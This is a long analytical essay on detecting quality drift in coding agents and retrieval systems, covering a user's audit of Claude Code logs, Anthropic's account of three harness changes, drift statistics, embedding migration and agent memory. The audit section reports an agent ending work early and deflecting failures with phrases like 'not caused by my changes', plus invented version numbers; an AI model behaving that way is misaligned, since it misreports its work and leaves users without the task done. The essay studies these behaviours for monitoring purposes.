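Reads per edit compares how much code the agent reads with how often it edits. The ratio can fall because the agent reads less or because it edits more, and here both happened. If only the read share had fallen, the ratio would have been 31.0/7.1, or 4.4. The rest of the fall came from the edit share doubling. Edits become more common when a project moves from planning to writing code.

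Edits to unread files are closer to a fault. An agent that hasn't read a file can insert new code between a comment and the function it describes, as happened in these sessions. Interruptions are a rough measure of outcomes, because each one means a person saw the work going wrong and pressed Escape.

The audit also counted stop-hook violations. A stop hook is a script that Claude Code runs when the agent is about to stop working. Vanik's script searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and sends the agent a message to continue. This happened 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, about ten times a day, compared with zero before.

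The zero is weak evidence because Vanik added each phrase after an incident, so the script could not have caught earlier instances of the same behaviour. Running the full list over every saved message from January onwards would give comparable counts. Some matches will also be false alarms, because an existing bug sometimes does cause a test to fail.

### Hidden reasoning and other limits of the audit

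The audit attributed the change to a loss of reasoning. Between March 5 and March 12, Anthropic stopped showing users the model's reasoning, and complaints grew in the same week. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that this changed only the display, not the amount of reasoning. He added that saved transcripts no longer contain the reasoning text, so a model that analyses them may wrongly conclude that the reasoning is gone.

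The audit's figures support him on this point. It estimated that by late February, before any reasoning was hidden, the median thinking block was 67% shorter than the baseline. The estimated reduction was 75% in the first days of March and 73% once all the reasoning was hidden.

Those lengths are uncertain because the audit estimated the length of the hidden text from each thinking block's signature, a string of characters attached to the block. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the two lengths correlated at 0.971. McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, while the readable text is only a summary. The signatures did get shorter, but a model that reasons in more, shorter blocks would produce the same fall in the median without reasoning less overall. Total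 signature length per task would be a better measure.

The baseline also rests on little data. The 72 edits to unread files in the good period were 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of only about 1,160, compared with nearly 15,000 in the period from March 8. Claude had deleted most of the January logs. The weekly ratio fell from 21.8 reads per edit in the last days of January to 6.3 a week later, when Vanik was still happy with the results, so the kind of work in progress evidently affects the ratio a lot. In early March, Vanik also increased the number of parallel sessions from 1–3 to 5–10 or more.

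Claude's analysis contains errors that a person should have caught. The categories of stop-hook violations add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, but the stated total is 173. The report lists 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 requests to the model, even though every prompt needs at least one request. The February request count must be incomplete, so the reported 80-fold increase in requests in March is unreliable. The read and edit shares agree with the ratios, but someone without a stake in the result should recompute them from the raw logs.

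### Three changes at Anthropic

Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reported on April 16 that some users suspected the company of saving computing power, which Anthropic denied. Fortune (2026) reported that several power users had cancelled their subscriptions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code's harness; the model's servers were working normally. The company had reversed or repaired all three changes by April 20.

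On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model thinks, and at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7.

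On March 26, a caching change introduced a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, including the reasoning behind earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic keeps recently used conversations in a cache to make this cheaper. Once a session has been idle for more than an hour, its conversation is no longer in the cache, so the change was meant to clear old reasoning once at that point and send less text. Instead, the software cleared the reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message mid-task, the agent lost even its reasoning for the current step. It still had a record of its actions, but without the reasons for them, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which probably explains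 why some users hit their usage limits sooner.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. An unrelated display change also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version didn't see it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words of text between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of testing beforehand had shown no harm. The engineers then removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on April 20. If the drop was three percentage points from a success rate of 60%, reliably detecting it would take about 2,100 graded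 tasks.

Willison concluded that the complaints had real causes in the harness, not the models. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, as OpenAI did during its Codex investigation. Anthropic also plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the instructions, and to gradually release changes that might lower quality.

### What the dates leave unexplained

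| Date | Change | Audit's reads per edit, by week |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | The model starts deciding for itself how long to think | 6.3 the week before, 5.2 that week, 2.8 the next |
| March 4 | Medium effort becomes the default | 3.2 the week before, 2.5 that week, 2.2 the next |
| March 26 | Caching bug | 2.0 that week, 1.6 in the week of March 30 |
| April 16 | Word limit | None, because the audit ended on April 1 |

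The ratio had already halved, from 6.3 to 3.2, before the earliest of the three changes in Anthropic's report. It halved again by the end of March. A weekly chart of the audit data looks like a slow decline, even though each of the three changes was sudden. Several sudden changes close together, combined with a changing workload, can produce that shape.

The lower effort setting seems too weak to explain the second halving. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested a later model, Opus 4.8, in Claude Code on 110 programming tasks at different effort levels. Its figures work out to 1.40 reads per edit at high effort and 1.35 at medium, a fall of about 3%. Between the highest and lowest levels tested, the ratio fell only from 1.64 to 1.17. Opus 4.6 may react more strongly in long sessions, but a claim that the effect is much larger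 would need separate evidence.

The default may not have applied to these sessions. In the discussion with bcherny, the audit's author wrote that they ran at maximum effort with self-chosen thinking time switched off. Another user said that this setting doesn't apply to subagents, the helper agents a session can start for research or review. Subagents made 26% of the audit's requests in March, so some of the work could still have run at a lower effort. Delegation might also have inflated the count of edits made without a prior read, because when a subagent reads a file and the main agent edits it, the main session's log shows only the edit.

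The leading possible causes of the February decline are the switch to adaptive thinking, which lets the model choose how long to think, the move to Opus 4.6 in the same month, and a change in the work itself. Some evidence implicates adaptive thinking. In a later exchange, bcherny examined five sessions from another user, all at high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated, but the user then reported similar trouble with it off. Anthropic's April report doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

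Rerunning a few dozen of the February tasks with the old and new settings would distinguish these causes, as long as Anthropic still served the older model. Users rarely keep the data they would need to do this. The audit warned that Claude Code deletes session logs after about three weeks by default, and recommended raising the limit to a year. Without that change, a team has no fixed baseline by the time it suspects a problem.

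### Comparing tool shares

The simplest summary of an agent's tool use is the share of calls that go to each kind of tool. *Between the Commits* (2026) found that Claude Code writes earlier events into the log again whenever it compacts a session, so the same call can appear several times. A team has to remove these copies before counting, which is easy because each event has an identifier.

The team should also classify calls by what they do, because an agent can read a file with the dedicated tool or with a shell command. In a generic harness that Badertdinov and Golubev tested, one such command, `sed -n`, made up 6.9% of file reads with Opus 4.6 and 58.8% with Opus 4.7. A monitor that ignored shell commands would show a steep drop in file reads. Badertdinov and Golubev's open-source classifier uses fixed rules to sort calls by purpose, and agreed with a panel of six language models on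 82.4% of the calls for which the panel reached a consensus.

The Jensen–Shannon distance, which PROXYDRIFT uses to compare requests, also works for tool shares. Here it is for the audit's first and last periods, with p and q as the two shares of each tool and m as their average:

| Tool | p, Jan 30 – Feb 12 | q, Mar 8 – 23 | m | ½[p log₂(p/m) + q log₂(q/m)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.3875 | 0.01126 |
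| Edit | 0.071 | 0.154 | 0.1125 | 0.01131 |
| Everything else | 0.464 | 0.536 | 0.5000 | 0.00187 |

The last column adds up to 0.0244, and the square root of that sum is the distance, 0.156. The share of edits moved by 8 points and the share of reads by 15, but edits contribute as much to the distance as reads because a change of a given size counts for more in a small category. The distance also stays finite when a tool is absent from one period, as *GEMCo* (2026) notes in a comparison of counselling data. This is useful when a release adds or removes a tool.

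The distance doesn't show the direction of a change. A change from the March shares back to the February ones would also score 0.156, so the shares should appear next to the chart.

There is also no universal threshold for a large distance, so each team has to measure the normal variation in its own data. Even with no change in the agent, two samples of 100 independent calls spread over three tools would typically be about 0.08 apart. *AgentMark* (2026) repeated the same tasks with the same agent and found average divergences of 0.18 on one benchmark and 0.46 on another. The comparable figure from the audit is 0.0244, the value before taking the square root. The *AgentMark* figures are much larger because individual runs vary far more than totals over thousands of calls.

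### Why sessions are the unit to count

Tool calls within a session depend on one another. A single request to rename a function in 300 places will produce a session with hundreds of edits and few reads. Session lengths also vary widely. In *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of real Claude Code and Codex logs, sessions average 101 tool calls, but the longest has more than 1,400.

Suppose a team has 100 sessions in a week. In 99 of them the agent makes 30 calls each, of which 40% are reads. The other session is a big renaming job with 1,400 calls, of which 10% are reads. The pooled read share is

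(99 × 12 + 140)/(99 × 30 + 1,400) = 1,328/4,370 = 30.4%.

If the normal share is 40%, a test that treats the 4,370 calls as independent has a standard error of 0.74 percentage points and puts the drop at 13 standard errors. Yet 99 of the 100 sessions were normal, and the average of the 100 session shares is 39.7%.

To test whether the distance could be due to chance, the team can shuffle its data between the two periods, as the single-token tests of model APIs do, but it should move whole sessions rather than single calls. All the calls from the renaming job then land in the same group in each shuffle, so the distances expected by chance include the job's effect.

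Even whole sessions may not be independent. Ten agents working in parallel on the same project share instructions, code and a deadline, so it's safer to shuffle all of a project's sessions from one day as a block. By that standard, the audit's 6,852 sessions from four projects provide far less information than 6,852 independent sessions would.

Monitoring several measures at once brings back the problem of repeated testing. Badertdinov and Golubev randomly split runs of the same agent into two halves and compared them on six measures, such as the number of actions and the share spent exploring. By chance alone, at least one measure differed significantly in 30.5% of the splits, but three or more differed in only 0.8%. An alarm that requires three measures to change would rarely go off by chance, but it would miss a fault that affects only one.

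### Order, length and repetition

Tool shares ignore the order of calls. One session might go read, read, edit, test, and another edit, read, read, test. Both consist of half reads, a quarter edits and a quarter tests, but in the second the agent changes the code before looking at it. Transition probabilities reveal the difference:

P(B | A) = number of times B directly follows A / number of times anything follows A.

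An edit follows a read half the time in the first session and never in the second. *IDE-Bench* (2026) calculates a table of these probabilities for each agent, along with reads per edit and the tools used before the first edit. With 20 tools the table has 400 cells, most of them nearly empty, so a monitor should group the tools into four or five kinds and treat the start of the session as a separate state. The table covers only adjacent calls, so to count edits to unread files, a program has to record which files the agent has opened.

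A rise in calls per task may mean only that users are bringing harder work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But among different agents' runs on the same task, the successful ones were usually longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones. Hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often, which explains why each agent's failed runs were longer overall. The team should therefore compare tasks of the same type or use a probe set.

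Repeated calls suggest that an agent is stuck. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), failed coding runs went through the editing loop 8.4 times on average and successful ones 5.1 times, and the editing tool returned errors more than twice as often in the failed runs. Task difficulty may also explain some of these differences. Badertdinov and Golubev use a stricter count that includes only failed calls that repeat the failed call immediately before them. It excludes running the same test after each edit, which is good practice.

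A monitor for the caching bug could have used the timestamps already in the logs to compare sessions with and without an idle gap of more than an hour. If the agent lost its record of why it had opened a file, it would probably open it again, so from March 26 onwards, repeated reads should have risen after such a gap.

### When a different pattern is an improvement

Agents can work in very different ways and do equally well. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of models whose success rates in the same harness were within one percentage point, yet every pair differed on at least two of the six measures. Fewer reads can mean that an agent searches better or opens larger parts of a file at once.

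Less reasoning isn't always harmful either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code that doesn't turn on extended thinking by default. Compared with the current release, the agent wrote about a quarter as much text and cost less than half as much per task, but it still passed 34 of 45 tasks, against 35 or 36. Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate drop in the pass rate, and short benchmark tasks may need less planning than Vanik's half-hour runs. Still, a monitor that treated every fall in output as damage would have flagged this large saving as a fault.

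Reading before editing may help agents do better. Across Mehtiyev and Assunção's 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68. But the agents that edited immediately mostly ran on older models, which would have solved fewer tasks anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that a given agent gets worse when it starts to read less.

A team can check whether editing unread files lowers task success by comparing sessions with and without such edits. Suppose that in the baseline period 75% of sessions succeed if the agent reads every file before editing it, and 60% succeed if it doesn't. When the share of sessions with edits to unread files rises from 10% to 40%, overall success should fall from 73.5% to 69%. If it does, the pattern is a useful early warning. If success stays at 73.5%, the agent has probably found a way to edit safely with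 less reading, and the team can accept the new pattern as its baseline. The team should compare sessions within one type of task, since difficult work may cause both the edits to unread files and the failures.

One way to measure a coding agent's outcomes is to check whether people keep its code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real sessions, compared the agents' code with what users later committed and found that 59% of it survived. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used public pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) from the weeks around Claude Code's model upgrades. Claude Code names the model in each commit by default, so these outcomes are easy to split by model. A team that also recorded the client version and effort setting could have separated the sessions before and after March 4. Measuring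 outcomes at a large scale is possible, as Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates success for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

### Simulated drift and real logs

Research on agent drift relies less on deployed agents than its wording suggests. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, but all 847 workflows and the labels for correct work were simulated. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and can't be used to estimate how often real agents drift.

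Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, including each tool's share of calls, the order of calls and their arguments. The measures are sensible, but averaging them can hide a change. Tool use has a weight of 0.25, and the alarm goes off when the index falls below 0.75. If tool use changed as much as the index can register and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the alarm would not go off.

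*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) measures how strongly each message shapes the next in real conversations. All 58 of its conversations between a person and a model came from one author. The researchers didn't test whether the method detects a known change or how often it raises false alarms.

Large sets of real logs now exist. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28 million tool calls, nearly all from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Neither was built to test drift detectors, which requires changes with known dates. Anthropic's report gives three such dates for Claude Code, March 4, March 26 and April 16, all within the period the first collection covers. Researchers could run a detector over the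 Claude Code sessions in that collection and check whether it raises an alarm soon after each date, and how often it raises one in the months before.

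## Document retrieval after the index or the embedding model changes

An agent can call its search tool as often as before, with similar queries, and get worse documents back. Each call still succeeds, so charts of latency, errors and each tool's share of calls stay flat.

### How a search finds its documents

The shop's software first splits its documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, because a whole policy manual covers too many subjects for one embedding. An embedding model converts each passage into its embedding, also called a vector, and the software stores the vectors in an index. When the agent searches, the same model embeds the query. The index then looks for the passages d with the highest cosine similarity to the query q,

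cos(q, d) = (q · d)/(‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent receives the text of the top k passages, for example the best five.

Comparing the query with every passage takes too long in a large collection, so most indexes use approximate nearest-neighbour search. In the widely used HNSW method, each vector is linked to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one vector and keeps moving to a linked vector that is closer to the query, until it finds none closer. The search examines only a small part of the collection, so it occasionally misses a good passage.

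| Cause of drift | Example | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stale documents | The old return policy stays in the index beside the new one | Sudden for one document, slow for the whole collection |
| Growing or shifting corpus (the whole collection) | Thousands of new product pages compete with the policy pages | Slow |
| New kinds of query | Customers ask about a payment method that no document covers | Slow |
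| Changed embedding model | A new model embeds the queries, but the index still holds the old model's vectors | Sudden |
| Degraded index | Deletions break the links to some passages | Slow |

*Still Fresh?* (2026) measured how a changing corpus affects retrieval by testing the same models on snapshots from 2024 and 2025. Most models scored lower on the later snapshot, but their ranking barely changed. An old benchmark can therefore still show which embedding model is best for a collection, but not how well that model works now.

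Index degradation is easy to overlook because the passages are still in the database. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) found that repeated insertions and deletions can leave some vectors unreachable by any search path. According to *SHINE* (2025), operators commonly rebuild the index after a certain number of deletions.

### Why an outdated document still scores well

Suppose the shop uploads its new 14-day return policy without deleting the old 30-day one, and a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. The question and the old policy are the same as last month, so their similarity is unchanged. The new policy differs only in the number of days, which the question doesn't mention, so its similarity is almost the same, and incidental details of wording can determine which version ranks first. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026)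 describes the same problem with a policy amended from 30 days to 60.

Tests on agent memory gave similar results. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found that facts had an average similarity of 0.812 to statements contradicting them and 0.800 to restatements. Changing one value often alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. In *StaleBench* (2026), similarity search ranked the current version of a fact first only 46.4% of the time.

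Language models often follow an outdated document even when they can answer correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. On questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, adding a genuine but outdated document made 30% of a Llama model's answers wrong and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Support agents often have such an instruction to keep them from inventing policies.

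Giving the models the relevant dates helped little, but stating when the old guidance had stopped applying helped much more. With that information, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The shop should therefore delete expired policies from the index or store an explicit end date with each one.

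Ranking newer documents higher is a cruder remedy. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses the score

0.7 × cos(q, d) + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days/14).

If the old return policy has a similarity of 0.82 and is 200 days old, it scores 0.57. The new one, which is five days old and has a similarity of 0.80, scores 0.79 and ranks higher. But a two-year-old warranty that is still in force, with a similarity of 0.90, scores only 0.63. A three-day-old product announcement with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.68 and would rank above it. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking that also uses signs that a document has been superseded. It reduced the share of answers spoiled by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 points, provided the dates were accurate.

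### Signals to track

Recall at k is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top k results. If a question has two relevant documents and one is in the top five, recall at 5 is 0.5. To measure it, the team needs a probe set that pairs questions with the documents that answer them. As with other probes, someone has to update the pairs when a policy changes. Otherwise, a search that still returns the old policy gets a perfect score.

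A search rerun on an unchanged index returns nearly the same passages, so recall is much less noisy than a pass rate on coding tasks. If 12 of 500 probes stop retrieving their expected document overnight, the index, the documents or the embedding model has changed.

| Signal | What a change can mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at k on the probe set | Known documents no longer reach the agent | Questions outside the set |
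| Overlap of the top k with a fixed baseline | Something has changed the results | Whether they got better or worse |
| Similarity of the best result | New kinds of query, or a new embedding model | Outdated documents |
| Share of searches with no result | Missing documents, a faulty filter or a similarity cutoff that no longer fits | Wrong documents |
| Age of the retrieved documents | The index has stopped receiving updates | Whether an old document still applies |

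Overlap requires no known answers, so a team can calculate it for any saved set of real queries. But it can fall when retrieval improves. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle they got as a present, and the team compares three sets of results:

| Situation | Top five results | Overlap with baseline | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Return policy, gift returns, warranty, delivery, kettle care | 100% | 2 of 2 |
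| The shop replaces the policy and adds a guide to returning appliances | New return policy, appliance returns, gift returns, warranty, delivery | 60% | 3 of 3 |
| The index loses the return policy | Gift returns, warranty, delivery, kettle care, opening hours | 80% | 1 of 2 |

The harmless change lowers overlap twice as much as the harmful one. Overlap can also fall on real data when retrieval improves. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two embedding models on a million passages. On average, 21.5% of the newer model's top ten results were not among the older model's top 50, so the overlap between the two top tens was at most 78.5%. Yet recall at 10 rose from 0.834 to 0.881.

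Overlap is most useful for finding when retrieval changed and choosing which results to read. A team can sort its saved queries by overlap and have someone compare the old and new results for the 20 with the least. The team should measure overlap by document instead of by passage, because splitting the same text at different points produces new passages and could bring the measured overlap close to zero.

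If index updates stop, the median age of the retrieved documents rises by about a day every day. A sudden jump in age suggests a different fault. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical legal agent whose index refresh replaces current precedents with outdated ones, and recommends recording index versions and refresh times. In that example, the refresh time alone would look normal because the refresh did run.

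Teams can also compare the index with the live collection. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) defines a coverage gap, which is 20% if the index holds 10,000 documents and the live collection holds 12,000. Its data couldn't show whether closing the gap improves retrieval, because every relevant document with a known date was older than the updates it considered. A few probe queries about the newest documents would show whether it does in a particular deployment.

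The team can also test retrieval by re-embedding a few hundred stored passages with the current model and searching for them. Each search should return the passage it was looking for, with a similarity close to 1. If the similarities are low throughout, the embedding model has changed. If they are normal but some passages are missing from the results, those passages may have become unreachable.

### Why old and new embeddings don't match

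Each embedding model learns its own coordinate system, so distances are meaningful only between vectors from the same model. For example, a model with two dimensions might place refund passages at (1, 0) and delivery passages at (0, 1). A new model whose coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees would place refund passages at (0, 1) and delivery passages at (−1, 0). Both models separate the two subjects equally well. But if a refund query is embedded with the new model and compared with the old index, it has a similarity of 0 to the refund passages and 1 to the delivery passages.

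The usual repair is to embed the whole corpus again with the new model. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, instead translates each new query into the old coordinates, so the old index can stay in service. The method embeds a sample of passages with both models. If bⱼ is the new vector of passage j and aⱼ the old one, it looks for the map g that minimises the average of

‖g(bⱼ) − aⱼ‖².

In the two-dimensional example, g is a 90-degree turn back. Real models have hundreds of dimensions and don't differ by an exact rotation, so Vejendla also tested more flexible maps, including a small neural network. The test upgraded a database of one million texts from the model MiniLM to MPNet, using 20,000 texts to learn the map. The table gives recall at 10 as a share of what full re-embedding achieves:

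| Texts | No map | Rotation | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| Short texts about emotions | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| News articles, from a much older kind of model (GloVe) | 21% | 59% | 72% |

The map adds less than 10 microseconds to a query and takes a minute or two to train. It is less clear how much computing it saves, because Vejendla says re-embedding a million texts takes about 100 GPU-hours in one comparison and half an hour to an hour in another. If the lower figure is right, a team with a million texts saves less than an hour of GPU time.

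The figures without a map are also hard to interpret, because Vejendla doesn't explain how the test handled vectors of different lengths. MiniLM's vectors contain 384 numbers and MPNet's 768, so an index built for one would normally reject queries from the other. In practice, a mismatch is most dangerous when both models produce vectors of the same length, because the search then runs without an error.

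A single map assumes that the two models differ in the same way everywhere. On an artificial database in which half the categories had changed differently from the rest, one map recovered 85% of recall, while two separate maps recovered 94%.

### Whether a translated query beats the old model

Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model would also have returned it, which measures agreement with the new model. The test queries were documents, not questions from users. Zhao and colleagues used search questions for which people had marked the relevant passages. They also argued that translating a query is worthwhile only if it finds more than the old model does, because an operator can keep embedding queries with the old model while the corpus waits for re-embedding.

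In an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the old model achieved 94.7% of the new model's recall. Mapping between the two models' embeddings with a rotation achieved 47%, and the best of five kinds of map achieved 64%. For one pair of code models, a map reached 98% of the new model's recall, but the old model reached 99.9%. Maps beat the old model on only one of 15 pairs, by at most 0.0044 in recall. For most upgrades, it's therefore better to keep using the old model with the old index until the new index is ready.

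Zhao and colleagues found a better way to use the new model early. The old index retrieves 50 candidates for each query, and the new model embeds and re-ranks them. In a switch from MiniLM to bge-base, this method came within 0.0023 of the recall the new model achieves with the whole corpus embedded, after embedding only 26.4% of it. Embedding 50 passages while the customer waits takes 31 to 187 milliseconds on the graphics card they used, and longer if the card is busy. The shop still has to embed every remaining passage before it can retire the old index.

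A planned migration also requires a new baseline for several signals. Embedding models differ in the scale of their similarity scores, so a cutoff of 0.75 that used to remove irrelevant passages may remove nearly everything after the switch. The team should run the probe set on both indexes beforehand, and store the embedding model's name and version with every vector and every query.

### Auditing coverage without known answers

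A probe set covers only documents that someone thought to include. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe a method from the bank JPMorgan Chase that looks for relevant documents a search has missed, without a list of correct ones. It works in six steps:

1. The system answers a question as usual, and the audit keeps the answer and the retrieved documents.
2. A language model lists the topics they cover, and the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
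3. It writes five further questions about topics that may be missing. Each must contain one of those names, numbers or dates, which keeps it close to the subject.
4. The same search tool retrieves up to 50 documents for each question.
5. A judge model decides whether each new document adds a topic, and the audit merges duplicates.
6. The audit repeats steps 3 to 5 until a round adds nothing, or until it reaches three rounds or 50 topics.

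In one example, a user of the bank's research assistant searched for "idr news", meaning news about the Indonesian rupiah. The answer covered five topics, including monetary policy and analysts' forecasts. The first round of questions added five more, such as the effect of a weaker rupiah on property developers' debts, and the second round added none. The gap count is therefore five. The gap rate is the number of added topics divided by the final total, or 5/10.

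The audit recovered at least 98% of the known relevant passages that the researchers had removed from the initial results. In a separate check, human annotators read 123 documents that the audit had found but three ordinary searches, each 500 results deep, had missed. They judged that 78.9% of these documents added information to the original answer.

### Separating the search from the judge and the reader

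A rise in the gap count could come from worse retrieval, from a judge that has become more generous, or from a reader model (the one that writes the answer) that now covers fewer topics. Joshi and colleagues fix the version and settings of every model in the audit. Even so, when the judge received identical prompts again, it repeated its verdict on whether a document was new in only 94.0% of cases. They therefore measured the remaining noise by running the same audit of 100 questions three times:

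| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, where correct documents are known | 0.897 | 0.0043 | 0.47% |
| Gap rate | 0.832 | 0.012 | 1.46% |
| Gap count per question | 3.77 | 0.19 | 5.04% |

If the models haven't changed and a measure moves by much more than this, the cause is probably in retrieval. A team that upgrades the judge has to rerun the old sample to find the new normal level.

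The reasoning is sound, but three runs give only a rough estimate of noise. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be up to about six times the measured one. With ten runs, it could be up to just under twice the measured one, and each run costs about $62.

A provider can change a pinned judge on its servers without the team noticing, even if the team logs the judge's identity with every run, as *MOSS* (2026) does for search and recommendations. A stronger check is to keep a frozen copy of the index and run the same questions against it and the live index on the same day. If both sets of results change, a model has probably changed. If only the live results change, the cause is in the live index or its documents.

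The measures that don't require known answers are much less sensitive than recall. In one test, Joshi and colleagues replaced a good search method with a simpler one that only matches words, and recall fell by about six points at the same number of results. The average gap count rose by only 0.28, and two audits of the same system typically differ by about √2 × 0.19, or 0.27, by chance. One audit before such a change and one after could easily miss it.

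The gap rate had almost no room to rise on one of the bank's live systems, where it averaged 0.991 and 94.5% of the 200 questions scored exactly 1. The 94.5% figure also doesn't fit the stated definition. A rate of 1 should mean that the original answer covered no topics, so all 1,101 topics from original answers would have to come from the other 11 questions. Those questions can hold at most 50 topics each, or 550 in total.

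Re:CAP is therefore more useful for showing engineers which topics a search misses than as an automatic alarm. It costs $0.59 to $2.05 per question on the benchmarks, so it suits a check before a new index goes live. The gap count can also rise as the corpus grows, because there are more topics for the search to miss.

### Which changed items to re-embed first

When someone edits a document, its stored vector still describes the old text. Re-embedding every edited item is the simplest policy, but it can be expensive for a coding agent that searches a large, busy repository. *When the Bill Falls* introduces CIPBench, a benchmark for deciding whether to re-embed an edited item. *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks 2,366 functions through 8,936 edits in ten open-source projects, using the projects' issue reports as queries and the functions linked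 to each issue as the correct results.

They then allowed each policy to re-embed only 30% of the functions. A query counted as harmed if its recall at 10 was at least 0.1 lower than it would have been after re-embedding everything:

| Which functions come first | Queries harmed |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7.3% |
| Most recently edited | 7.6% |
| Most often retrieved | 6.0% |
| Most substantive edits in their history | 4.0% |
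| Largest actual movement of the embedding | 3.1% |

The last policy is only a reference, because nobody knows how far an embedding will move before computing the new one. Among the policies that can be used in practice, counting substantive edits was clearly best on average, while putting recent edits first did no better than chance. Adding three more signals to the edit count, including how often searches retrieve a function, didn't improve the results. In this benchmark, the count covers all edits since the stored vector was made, so it partly measures how outdated the vector is.

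The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect on retrieval. In the web framework Flask, one function's embedding still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the old version after an edit, yet recall for a query fell from 1 to 0.5. The function was probably near the bottom of the top ten, where a small change could push it out. Another function went through four moderate edits, and recall for its query stayed at 1 until the fourth, when it dropped to 0. A rule that judges each edit separately can miss this cumulative change, so the software should compare the current text with the text it last embedded.

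That comparison also shows which functions don't need to be embedded again. If the two texts are identical, for instance because a developer made a change and later reversed it, the embedding would be identical too. Skipping these functions avoided 49.2% of the embedding work in one project but less than 3% in six of the ten. Functions in which only the comments changed still need to be embedded again, because the embedding model processes comments as well as code.

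These results apply to code and to one embedding model. With two other models, the functions whose changes affected retrieval overlapped only partly with the original set. A shop with a few hundred policy pages doesn't need a ranking and can re-embed each page as soon as it is edited. It should replace the stored text at the same time, since many indexes return a stored copy of each passage to the agent. If an edited return policy is still waiting to be re-embedded, the agent may find the right page but quote the old deadline.

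## Memory the agent writes for itself

An agent writes its own memory, unlike a shop's policy documents, which people write. After a session, it may store a fact about the customer, a summary of the conversation or a lesson about how to do the task. Later sessions usually find these entries by embedding search, so changing the embedding model can break memory retrieval as well as document retrieval. Through memory, the agent's past outputs also become its later inputs, whereas searching a document index doesn't change the documents.

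*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this loop with two equations, which in simplified form are

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ)) and Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

The agent π uses the request xₜ and what the search R finds in the memory Mₜ to choose an action aₜ. The update rule U then builds the next memory from the old one, the request, the action and its result oₜ. An error in the memory can therefore change an action, which in turn affects the next memory.

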